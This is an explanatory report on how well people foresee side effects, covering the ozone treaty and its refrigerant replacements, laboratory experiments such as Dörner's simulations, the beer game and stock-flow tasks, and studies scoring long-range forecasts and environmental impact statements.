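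Growth of 3 percent a year would have made production about ten times higher by 2065 than in 1987. Even without a treaty, some governments would probably have acted long before then, once the hole had appeared. The simulations assume unlimited growth, so they probably show a worse outcome than would really have happened. Axios's *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) quotes a scientist on a smaller claim that needs less guesswork: the 2025 hole would have been more than a million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier.

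Because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, the treaty also had the large unintended benefit of slowing global warming. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*, the effects panel's 2020 update, reports that the treaty prevented between a quarter and a third of the rise in air temperature, depending on the period.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

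The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. The executive summary of the next assessment, which updates the evidence on ozone trends, is out. The full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

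The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. American government scientists attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds and still expected recovery later this century, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026).

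The recovery dates are also less certain than they look. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* warns that a small change in ozone can shift them considerably, and recommends instead estimating how much of the loss will be repaired by a fixed date. According to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, ozone outside the polar regions rose by only about 0.3 percent a decade between 1996 and 2020. At that pace, a further loss of 0.3 percent would delay recovery by about a decade. The same study simulates a loss of 0.29 percent from ambitious growth in rocket launches, although its estimate for slower growth is consistent with no loss.

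Assumptions about people's behaviour have also failed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended by 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Large parts of the world have no such stations nearby. In November 2026 countries discussed building more but couldn't agree on how to run them.

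The other assumption concerned feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other products. The treaty exempts them. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to a belief that only 0.5 percent would escape. Governments also expected production to fall. Instead, feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 percent had escaped.

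Reimann and colleagues expect this to delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, to about 2073. Their date without the delay, 2066, is much later than the official estimate of 2040 for most of the world, probably because they track chlorine and bromine instead of ozone itself. The length of the delay is therefore more useful than the date.

### Replacements that warm the climate

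Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to the ozone layer. But HFCs trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, the usual replacement in fridges and car air conditioners, warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Scientists knew this by around 1990, when companies were only starting to switch.

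The CFC that HFC-134a replaced causes more than 10,000 times as much warming as the same mass of carbon dioxide, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But as air conditioning spread, HFC use grew by 10 to 15 percent a year, and total emissions threatened to cancel much of the benefit. Countries missed the opportunity to move directly to gases that do neither kind of harm, where those were practical.

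In 2016, after seven years of negotiation, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the treaty. Rich countries must cut them by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 percent by the mid-2040s. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that HFC emissions would otherwise have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, from 1.45 to 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It estimates that the cuts will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

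### Paying factories to destroy a waste gas

The worst side effect came from a different treaty, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22, another CFC replacement, also produce a small amount of HFC-23, a waste gas they used to release into the air. Under the protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell the credits to polluters in rich countries. Each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

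If a factory made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and HFC-23 amounted to 3 percent of that, destroying the 300 tonnes of waste would earn about 3.5 million credits, worth €35 million at €10 each. Destroying the gas cost well under €1 per credit. A manager who halved the waste by improving the process would lose half of the credit income. In 2007 the American researcher Michael Wara estimated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

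The scheme's officials anticipated part of this problem, so they admitted only factories that were already operating and capped the share of waste that could earn credits. Even so, Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that two plants had produced less waste gas when they could not claim credits for it. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that Russian plants under a similar scheme produced record amounts of waste gas once they could earn more credits by producing more of it.

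Making extra gas just to destroy it leaves the air no worse, but the buyer of the resulting credits may then emit more carbon dioxide with no real cut to offset it. To the extent that factories did this, the scheme had a perverse result. Where a factory would have released the gas anyway, destroying it cut emissions at very low cost.

The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. The Kigali Amendment now requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, with no payment per tonne. Atmospheric measurements still show more HFC-23 than countries' reports account for. In November 2026 the treaty's members responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking the scientific panel for further analysis.

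### The dispute over trifluoroacetic acid

To replace HFCs, many companies have chosen hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which cause very little warming because they break down within days or weeks. HFO-1234yf, the most common HFO in car air conditioners, turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries TFA into rivers, soil and drinking water, where almost nothing breaks it down. HFC-134a also produces TFA, but only about 7 to 20 percent of its molecules turn into it, compared with practically all molecules of HFO-1234yf. Replacing HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf therefore produces 5 to 14 times as much TFA for each molecule that leaks.

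The treaty's effects panel has judged the risk from this TFA to be minimal up to 2100, because expected concentrations are far below those that harmed organisms in tests. In 2024 Hans Peter Arp and colleagues argued that this comparison is the wrong test for a substance that can only accumulate. The safety margin gets smaller every year, and removing TFA from water is difficult and expensive. In 2025 the EU opened a consultation on a German proposal to classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, partly because the young of exposed rabbits had malformed eyes. Manufacturers reply that the doses in such studies were vastly higher than anyone's exposure.

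TFA also comes from pesticides and some medicines, so a ban on HFOs would not stop the build-up. The panel is probably right about present exposure, but the critics have the better argument about what to do while the toxicity is uncertain, because if TFA proves harmful at low doses, nobody will be able to remove it from the world's groundwater. Some alternatives, such as propane and ammonia, produce no TFA. Propane is flammable and ammonia is poisonous, hazards that CFCs were introduced to avoid, but modern equipment can use less of these refrigerants and contain them better.

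### Why this case went well

Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could therefore control the gases at a few factories instead of in millions of kitchens. The largest producers also expected to sell the replacements, so a worldwide ban hurt them much less than a ban in one country would have.

Many substitutes for CFCs were not yet available in 1987, although people often say they were. DuPont had stopped looking for them when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed its search once regulation seemed likely. Electronics companies had considered CFC solvents essential, yet within a few years they were cleaning circuit boards with water or had changed the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The treaty helped create the substitutes that made compliance affordable, so forecasts that treated the technology of 1987 as fixed would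 have overstated the cost.

The harm was also unusually easy to measure. Instruments could track both the chemicals and the ozone, and scientists could link the two once they understood the cloud reactions. It was also lucky that industry had chosen CFCs over bromine compounds, because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine compounds might have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, before chemists could explain it.

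Other chemicals under the same treaty provide a rough test of these explanations. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to sterilise soil, had many users and no single good substitute. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but American strawberry growers won exemptions for another decade. Governments depend on the few factories that emit HFC-23 to report what they release, although having so few sources should make it easy to control. The same panels and rules have worked less well for both chemicals, so good scientific advice was not enough on its own.

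The conditions are even rarer outside the treaty. The arsenic in Bangladesh was measurable, but it was in millions of privately owned wells. Carbon dioxide has had an international scientific panel since 1988, but it comes from fuels that nearly every industry uses. The closest parallels to CFCs are other long-lasting industrial chemicals that a few firms make, such as the refrigerants that break down into TFA.

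## Laboratory experiments on foreseeing side effects

Governments faced the ozone problem only once, so nobody can tell how often others in their position would have done as well. In a laboratory, dozens of people can face the same problem. If the problem is simulated, the researcher also knows exactly how it works and therefore which side effects each person could have expected.

### Dörner's simulated places

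Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, observed that most people who write to newspapers about complicated political problems think they could do much better if given the chance. He used computer simulations to let people try.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave 12 people almost unlimited power over Tanaland, an invented East African region of farmers and cattle herders. They had to improve life there over ten simulated years. Most provided better medical care and more food, which worked well at first but ended in famine. The food supply grew by roughly the same amount each year, while the population grew by roughly the same percentage. Suppose a region has 1,000 people and food for 1,500. If the population grows by 10 percent a year and the harvest feeds 100 more people each year, after five years there are about 1,600 people and food for 2,000. After ten years there are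 about 2,600 people and food for only 2,500.

Some participants also killed the rats and monkeys that ate the crops. Insects then multiplied because fewer animals were eating them, and leopards that had eaten the monkeys killed cattle instead.

In a larger study, 48 people each acted as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town that owned its main employer, a watch factory, for ten simulated years over several sessions. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), many of them left the town with failing businesses and rampant unemployment. The successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and treated their first ideas as guesses to check. The others tended to jump from one subject to the next or concentrate on a detail they could manage, as one did by working out how far the average pensioner had to walk to a telephone box.

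*notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's summary of Dörner's book about these studies, partly explains side effects by people's tendency to list the goals they haven't yet met and forget the ones they have. For example, someone who wants to stop insects from eating crops doesn't list preserving the ecosystem as a goal, because it already works. Another error is to redefine failure, for instance by deciding that a famine is useful because it reduces overpopulation.

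Another objection in the summary is that Dörner looked for differences between good and bad mayors only after seeing their results. With so many things to compare among 48 people, some differences will appear by chance. Good results may also have caused the good mayors' behavior, since it is easier to ask calm, thoughtful questions when the town is doing well.

Dörner's team tested one possible cause directly by training some of the mayors beforehand. Funke, another German psychologist, notes that people often overlook this part of the study because its results were unimpressive. The trained mayors found the training useful, but they governed about as well as the rest. More attention went to the finding that intelligence tests barely predicted who would succeed. But in 2015 Matthias Stadler and colleagues pooled many later studies of such simulations and found a moderate correlation, about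 0.43, between intelligence and performance.

Dörner and Güss have since used three more simulations, including one about semi-nomads in the Sahel, to draw up a list of 24 kinds of error. Like Merton's list, it doesn't show how often each error ruins a real project.

### The beer game

Lohhausen had so many interacting parts that it is hard to say exactly what went wrong for any one mayor. The beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, is much simpler. Four players run a supply chain. The retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case they have in stock and $1 a week for each case they owe. They try to keep their team's total cost down, but they are not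 allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working paper behind a well-known 1989 article, reports an experiment in which players run a beer supply chain. Customers ordered four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on, and nothing else changed from outside. Yet players ran out of beer, ordered more and more, and then had far too much. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week.

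Sterman analysed 44 players in 11 games and discarded the other 37 games because of bookkeeping errors. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule in a simulation. He couldn't calculate the lowest possible costs, which would have been no higher than the rule's. But he chose the rule's settings to suit the customers' actual orders, which the players didn't know in advance, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

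He explained the swings by fitting a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on the way)

Here *a* is the share of any shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and *b* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. Sterman compares a player with a low *b* to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come yet.

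Suppose a player is 10 cases short, tries to correct the whole shortage at once, and waits three weeks for a delivery. If b is 1, the player orders 10 extra cases once, and if b is 0, the player orders 10 extra cases each week for three weeks, 30 in all. With the average b in Sterman's games, 0.34, the player would order about 21 extra cases, about twice as many as needed.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. Many said they would have done better with a better forecast of demand, and few suspected that their own orders had caused the trouble. A player who ignored the beer already ordered but not yet delivered would have done badly even with a perfect forecast of customer demand. People who mistake the delayed effects of their own actions for outside events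 will try to predict outside events rather than the effects of what they do.

Forgetfulness is only part of the explanation. In 2014 Rachel Croson and colleagues, including Sterman, reported games in which every player knew that customer demand would stay constant. Orders still fluctuated, but less when players had less reason to worry about what their partners might do. Players who order too much may therefore be protecting themselves against other people's mistakes.

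Sterman also doubts that real managers forget what they have ordered. He thinks the error is more likely in markets where nobody can see the total supply on the way, such as commercial construction, where each developer knows only about its own unfinished offices.

### Bathtubs and department stores

Even the beer game combines several difficulties, so researchers ran simpler experiments that tested only whether people understand accumulation, as in the bathtub model of a pollutant.

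In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave students at MIT's business school a graph of water flowing into and out of a tub and asked them to draw the amount of water in the tub over time. The average mark was 77 percent when the inflow switched between two steady rates, and 48 percent when it rose and fell gradually. These marks include credit for partly correct drawings, and Cronin (2007) reports that only 36 percent of students answered correctly. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote the right equations but then drew a curve unrelated to them.

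Another question described a factory whose weekly orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 and which needs four weeks to increase production. By then its inventory has fallen by 4,000, so it has to make more than 11,000 a week for a while to refill the warehouse. Only 44 percent of students drew production rising above orders.

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) used a question about people entering and leaving a department store. In one version, students saw the first two rows of numbers below and had to say when the store held the most people and when it held the fewest. The last row, which they did not see, gives the solution.

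| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Change since the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

Finding the peak takes no arithmetic. More people enter than leave in each of the first six minutes, the numbers are equal in the seventh, and more people leave than enter after that. The store is therefore fullest around minute 7. It is emptiest at the end, because the later losses are twice as large as the earlier gains. Of the 78 MIT graduate students who saw this table, 54 percent correctly identified when the store was fullest and 45 percent when it was emptiest.

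In the original version, 173 students saw a graph covering 30 minutes. 96 percent correctly identified when the most people entered, so nearly all of them could read the graph. But only 44 percent correctly identified when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute in which the number of people was rising fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock rises and falls with the flow into it.

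The same mistake may explain why many people expect a persistent pollutant to decline as soon as emissions are cut. Cronin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which most adults expected the amount of greenhouse gas in the air to rise and fall with emissions.

Cronin and colleagues also tested several possible explanations for the students' poor performance. Changing the story to bathtubs or cars made no clear difference, though only 47 people took part. Motivation made no clear difference either. In another group, 32 undergraduates could go home early once they had answered everything correctly, but only 16 percent found the peak on the first attempt. By the sixth attempt 81 percent had found it, though some may have guessed, since they knew which answers were wrong.

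*Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* has since replicated the error with 400 participants. Gonzalez (2017) found that the shapes of the lines on the graph did not cause it. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier (2018), in *Iconic signs and stock flow performance*, found that replacing the lines with small pictures of babies and coffins did not help.

Other researchers think much of the failure comes from how the question is worded and presented. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, got "completely opposite results" when they changed the description, the questions and the graphs. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* tested 277 people of varied ages and backgrounds. About 80 percent answered correctly when the problem was presented entirely in words, and smaller changes, such as stating the starting amount,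 also helped.

Putting the problem into words isn't enough to make it easy. When Cronin and colleagues wrote out the store's 24 numbers as sentences, only 47 percent of students found the peak. Most people can probably reason about accumulation when somebody sets out the problem clearly, but probably often don't recognise it for themselves. This makes the experiments weaker evidence about human ability than the researchers first thought. They are still good evidence about how people read charts, because an official who sees a graph of annual emissions gets the problem in roughly its harder form.

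Teaching can help people answer these questions. MIT students did better on the department store task after an introductory course in modelling such systems. They had just spent weeks studying the subject, though, and may do less well when nobody tells them that a problem is about accumulation. In a small pilot study, Strohhecker found that people who understood accumulation better were no better at managing a simulated stock.

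### Lists of possible harms

Unlike these tasks, most attempts to help inventors anticipate the effects of their own work involve questions with no right answer, so researchers usually count how many possible harms people think of.

In 2023 Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their research. Most thought it was important to consider these consequences, but few did. They had no procedure for it, and universities rewarded them for publishing quickly. The study suggests that some harms go unforeseen because nobody has tried to foresee them, though it did not measure how many possible consequences the researchers could think of or whether their predictions were correct.

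In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring researchers to describe the wider effects of their work. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted 300 of these statements by theme. Because the statements are dated, someone could also compare them with what later happened, though that was not the study's purpose.

Software can help people think of more possible harms. In 2024 Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues tested BLIP, a program that uses a language model to collect and summarise reports of harm from online articles. Fifteen researchers listed more harms, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or by searching the web. The same year, Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, which shows developers news of past AI failures and suggests who might be hurt by the application they are building. In a trial with 42 people, users became better at naming possible harms on their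 own. Neither team tracked which harms later occurred, so the trials don't show whether the tools help people predict harms correctly.

A workshop can serve a similar purpose without software. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology*, asked 24 people to imagine the consequences of devices that record a touch, such as a hug, and replay it elsewhere. The participants included possible users, specialists in fields such as law and psychology, and researchers who work on touch devices. They started with a "what if" and traced its effects, then the effects of those effects. They raised the risk of physical harassment from a distance and asked who may keep a recorded touch. These concerns are sensible, but nobody yet knows how many will prove correct or what the group missed.

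Listing more possible harms can improve or worsen foresight. Suppose a team lists 5 harms, 2 of which later occur, and a tool helps it list 15, of which 3 occur. The team has foreseen one more real harm, but the share of its warnings that come true has fallen from 40 to 20 percent. If checking each warning takes little time and the extra harm is serious, the longer list is worth having. If the team has time to check only 5, it needs to know which 5 to choose, and the trials didn't test whether teams can do this.

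### Living in a simulated future

Researchers can put people in a simulated future and observe how they behave, instead of asking them to imagine how others will behave. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose making this a regular branch of behavioural science. They hope it can ease Collingridge's dilemma by providing evidence about a technology while people can still change it.

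Some experiments use only a written description of a technology, while others use virtual reality or a robot that a hidden person controls. The Moral Machine project collected over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Related surveys found that people want such cars to save as many lives as possible, but would rather buy one that protects its passengers.

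Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not behave as real users will, society may change, and the technology may turn out differently. Around 2004, for example, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve people's mental abilities, but the field went in another direction. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that are nearly ready and whose effects are moderate and quick.

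The proposal includes no test of how accurate such experiments have been. It cites the influence of the driverless car studies on policy debates and laws as evidence of success, but a wrong prediction can also be influential. Driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco by 2024, so a fair test is becoming possible.

Rahwan and colleagues quote a remark that good science fiction should predict the traffic jam as well as the car. One experiment came close to doing that. In 2018 Mustafa Harb and colleagues reported giving 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week, to imitate owning a driverless car. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83 percent, partly because people sent the car on errands without them. The figure is a poor forecast of traffic because the sample was small and a free chauffeur is a novelty. But the experiment measured what people did, and researchers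 can later compare its figure with the change in travel among people who own driverless cars.

### Hours in a game and decades outside

A week with a chauffeur can't show whether people would move further from work once commuting became pleasant, and those moves might affect traffic more than the errands do. Rahwan and colleagues accept this limit. For example, they think an experiment could study which traits parents would choose for an embryo, but would struggle to show how those choices might change the stigma attached to the traits parents didn't choose over time.

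Simulations such as Lohhausen avoid the problem by compressing ten years into a few afternoons. In one way this makes foresight easier than in real life, because players see the result of a decision within the hour. A real mayor may have left office by the time the result appears, and it could have a dozen other causes. The game is harder in other ways, because most players are beginners who work alone and can't commission a study, telephone an ecologist or take a month to think. Failure rates in these games therefore can't be used to estimate how often real planners fail.

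Games are better at showing that a particular mistake doesn't depend on missing information. The students in the department store experiment had every number they needed, so more data would not have helped. This supports Merton's view that error and ignorance are separate causes.

A simulation game cannot test whether people would discover a mechanism that nobody knows about, because the designer has to program every side effect. A simulation of the stratosphere written in 1980 would have left out the cloud reactions that caused the ozone hole, so a player could have managed it perfectly without seeing the hole form.

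The designer of a simulation can also be wrong about the effects it includes. In Tanaland, better medical care led to famine because the population kept growing. In many real countries, parents had fewer children after child mortality fell. A player who counted on this happening in Tanaland would have failed the game, even though their expectation matched what happened in those countries.

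## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A long-range forecast can take decades to check. Few researchers start a study that they can't finish for 25 years, so much of the evidence comes from old forecasts that someone later collected and scored. The results depend heavily on the scoring method.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a forecast with a probability is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

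Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that disease will spread beside one new reservoir and a 20 percent chance beside another, and it spreads only beside the first. The scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for an average of 0.025. If disease had spread beside both, the second forecast would have scored 0.64 and the average would have been 0.325. A forecaster who said 50 percent each time would have averaged 0.25 in either case.

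Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. About 30 percent of new American drugs have a notable safety action within ten years, so somebody who said "30 percent" about every drug would be well calibrated but couldn't tell a regulator which ones to watch.

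A good Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 5 dams in 100 cause an outbreak, someone who always predicts no outbreak scores 0.05, which looks excellent. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with a simple baseline, such as predicting no change, extending the recent trend, or giving every case the average rate.

### Old forecasts about technology

Most old technology forecasts come without probabilities, so researchers can only count how many came true. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) did this for about 300 forecasts. It counted a forecast as a success only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 or 39 percent succeeded, compared with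 14 percent of longer ones. Forecasts based on numerical data were the best at predicting when something would happen, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Mullins found 769 such forecasts in 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. Of the 435 that Mullins could check, about 35 percent succeeded. Many of the failures were errors in timing. In the main statistical sample of 423 forecasts, 236 of the events had happened at some point, but only 152 close enough to the predicted date. Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that forecasts of more than 20 years did about as well as forecasts of ten.

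Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those based on expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so the gap may show only that this study was poor. Forecasts about population succeeded 41 percent of the time and those about the economy 18 percent. Population may be easier to forecast because many of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born.

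Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time and concluded that every method was better than guessing. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for expert opinion, which had a success rate below 21 percent. The statistical test could detect only whether a method was worse than guessing, so its failure to show that experts were worse isn't evidence that they were better.

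Other researchers have found much higher success rates. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they expected to appear by 2000. A panel in Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) rated fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were right. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) assessed 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

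| Review | Forecasts checked | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, longer forecasts only | 11 or more | Event near the predicted date | 14 percent |
| Mullins | 435 on six subjects | 10 or more | Event near the predicted date | 35 percent |
| Albright | 100 on technology | 33 | Panel's judgement of "good and timely" | Under 50 percent |
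| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | About 20 to 30 | Technology available by 2020, with partial credit | 76 percent |

Much of the difference between 14 and 76 percent comes from the rules for selecting and scoring forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any advanced country had tested it, sold it or used it experimentally, even at an early stage. They also left out vague forecasts and removed the forecasters' caveats. Their study has no baseline, so it doesn't show how many of the technologies were already close to working in the 1990s. Kott and Perconti were both senior managers at the Army's research laboratory, which relies on such forecasts to plan its work.

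Open Philanthropy, an American funder that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, commissioned Mullins's study and then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. One problem is that the study treats every forecast as a prediction of a date. In 1980, for example, an American government report forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the number was only slightly off, but the study measures the error by when the population reached 6.35 billion.

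Open Philanthropy concluded more broadly that we can't learn much from most old long-range forecasts. Many are too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no standard of reliability. Others are precise, but nobody collected the figures needed to check them. Few include probabilities, and few can be compared with a baseline. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since even those who wrote the most famous studies apparently never went back to check whether their forecasts came true.

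Some forecasting errors can be detected before the predicted date. Sarma and colleagues describe two surveys, a year apart, that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2060 in the first survey and 2047 in the second, so at least one must be wrong by more than six years. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When the later survey asked about the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to use, the median was 2116.

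### Nuclear weapons and national borders

The best record of long-range probability forecasts comes from politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both times, they estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

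| Question and years ahead | Always predict no change | Always give the average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

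*Average Brier scores. Lower is better.*

Both groups usually beat the baselines, even though one of them, the average rate, relies on hindsight that no forecaster had. Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly beat non-specialists. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave the countries that declared weapons an average chance of 72 percent and the rest 9 percent, compared with 52 and 13 percent for non-specialists. When specialists put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for non-specialists, so their advantage didn't come simply from raising the alarm more often.

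Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and errors grew about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. In 1997, one nuclear specialist reasoned that many countries could build a bomb but had strong reasons not to, and picked out South Asia and North Korea as the likely exceptions. Such knowledge of motives and engineering stays useful for decades, which may explain why nuclear weapons were easier to forecast.

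The evidence is still thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance of being right. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest 10 percent, which made 65 percent of their answers zero.

Forecasters can also have a good record despite a dangerous mistake. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but a war would have reversed the ranking. The Brier score also penalizes missed disasters lightly. A forecaster who gave a disaster a 1 percent chance scores 0.98 if it happens, and one who gave it 10 percent scores 0.81. For such risks, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic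 score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The two forecasters then score 4.6 and 2.3, so the first does twice as badly.

The study also found a mistake that matters for delayed harms. If an event has the same probability f each year, its probability over T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A risk of 1 percent a year becomes a 63 percent risk over a century. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance of happening within five years raised that estimate too little for longer periods. A planner who makes the same mistake will underestimate how much a small yearly risk from a dam grows over a hundred years.

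### Audits of environmental impact statements

Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project, and many other countries have adopted similar rules. These statements forecast the side effects of particular projects, so they are more relevant to unintended consequences than forecasts of new weapons are. Auditors have found the statements hard to check, even though they can inspect the finished projects.

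In 1984 Ronald Bisset reported on four large British projects whose assessments contained 791 predictions. He could check only 77 of them, and 57 of those were probably accurate, which is 74 percent of the predictions he could check but only 7 percent of the total. In 1987 Paul Culhane reported similar results for 239 forecasts from 29 American statements. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were plainly close to what happened, and many of the others were too vague to be wrong.

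Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements focused on numerical predictions. Only about 3 percent of the country's statements had monitoring data good enough to test them. Average accuracy was 44 percent, on a scale where a prediction of half or twice the true value scores 50 percent. Errors tended to be larger when the impact turned out worse than predicted, with an average accuracy of 33 percent, compared with 53 percent otherwise. Projects with good monitoring may also have had more careful assessments, in which case average accuracy across all projects would be lower.

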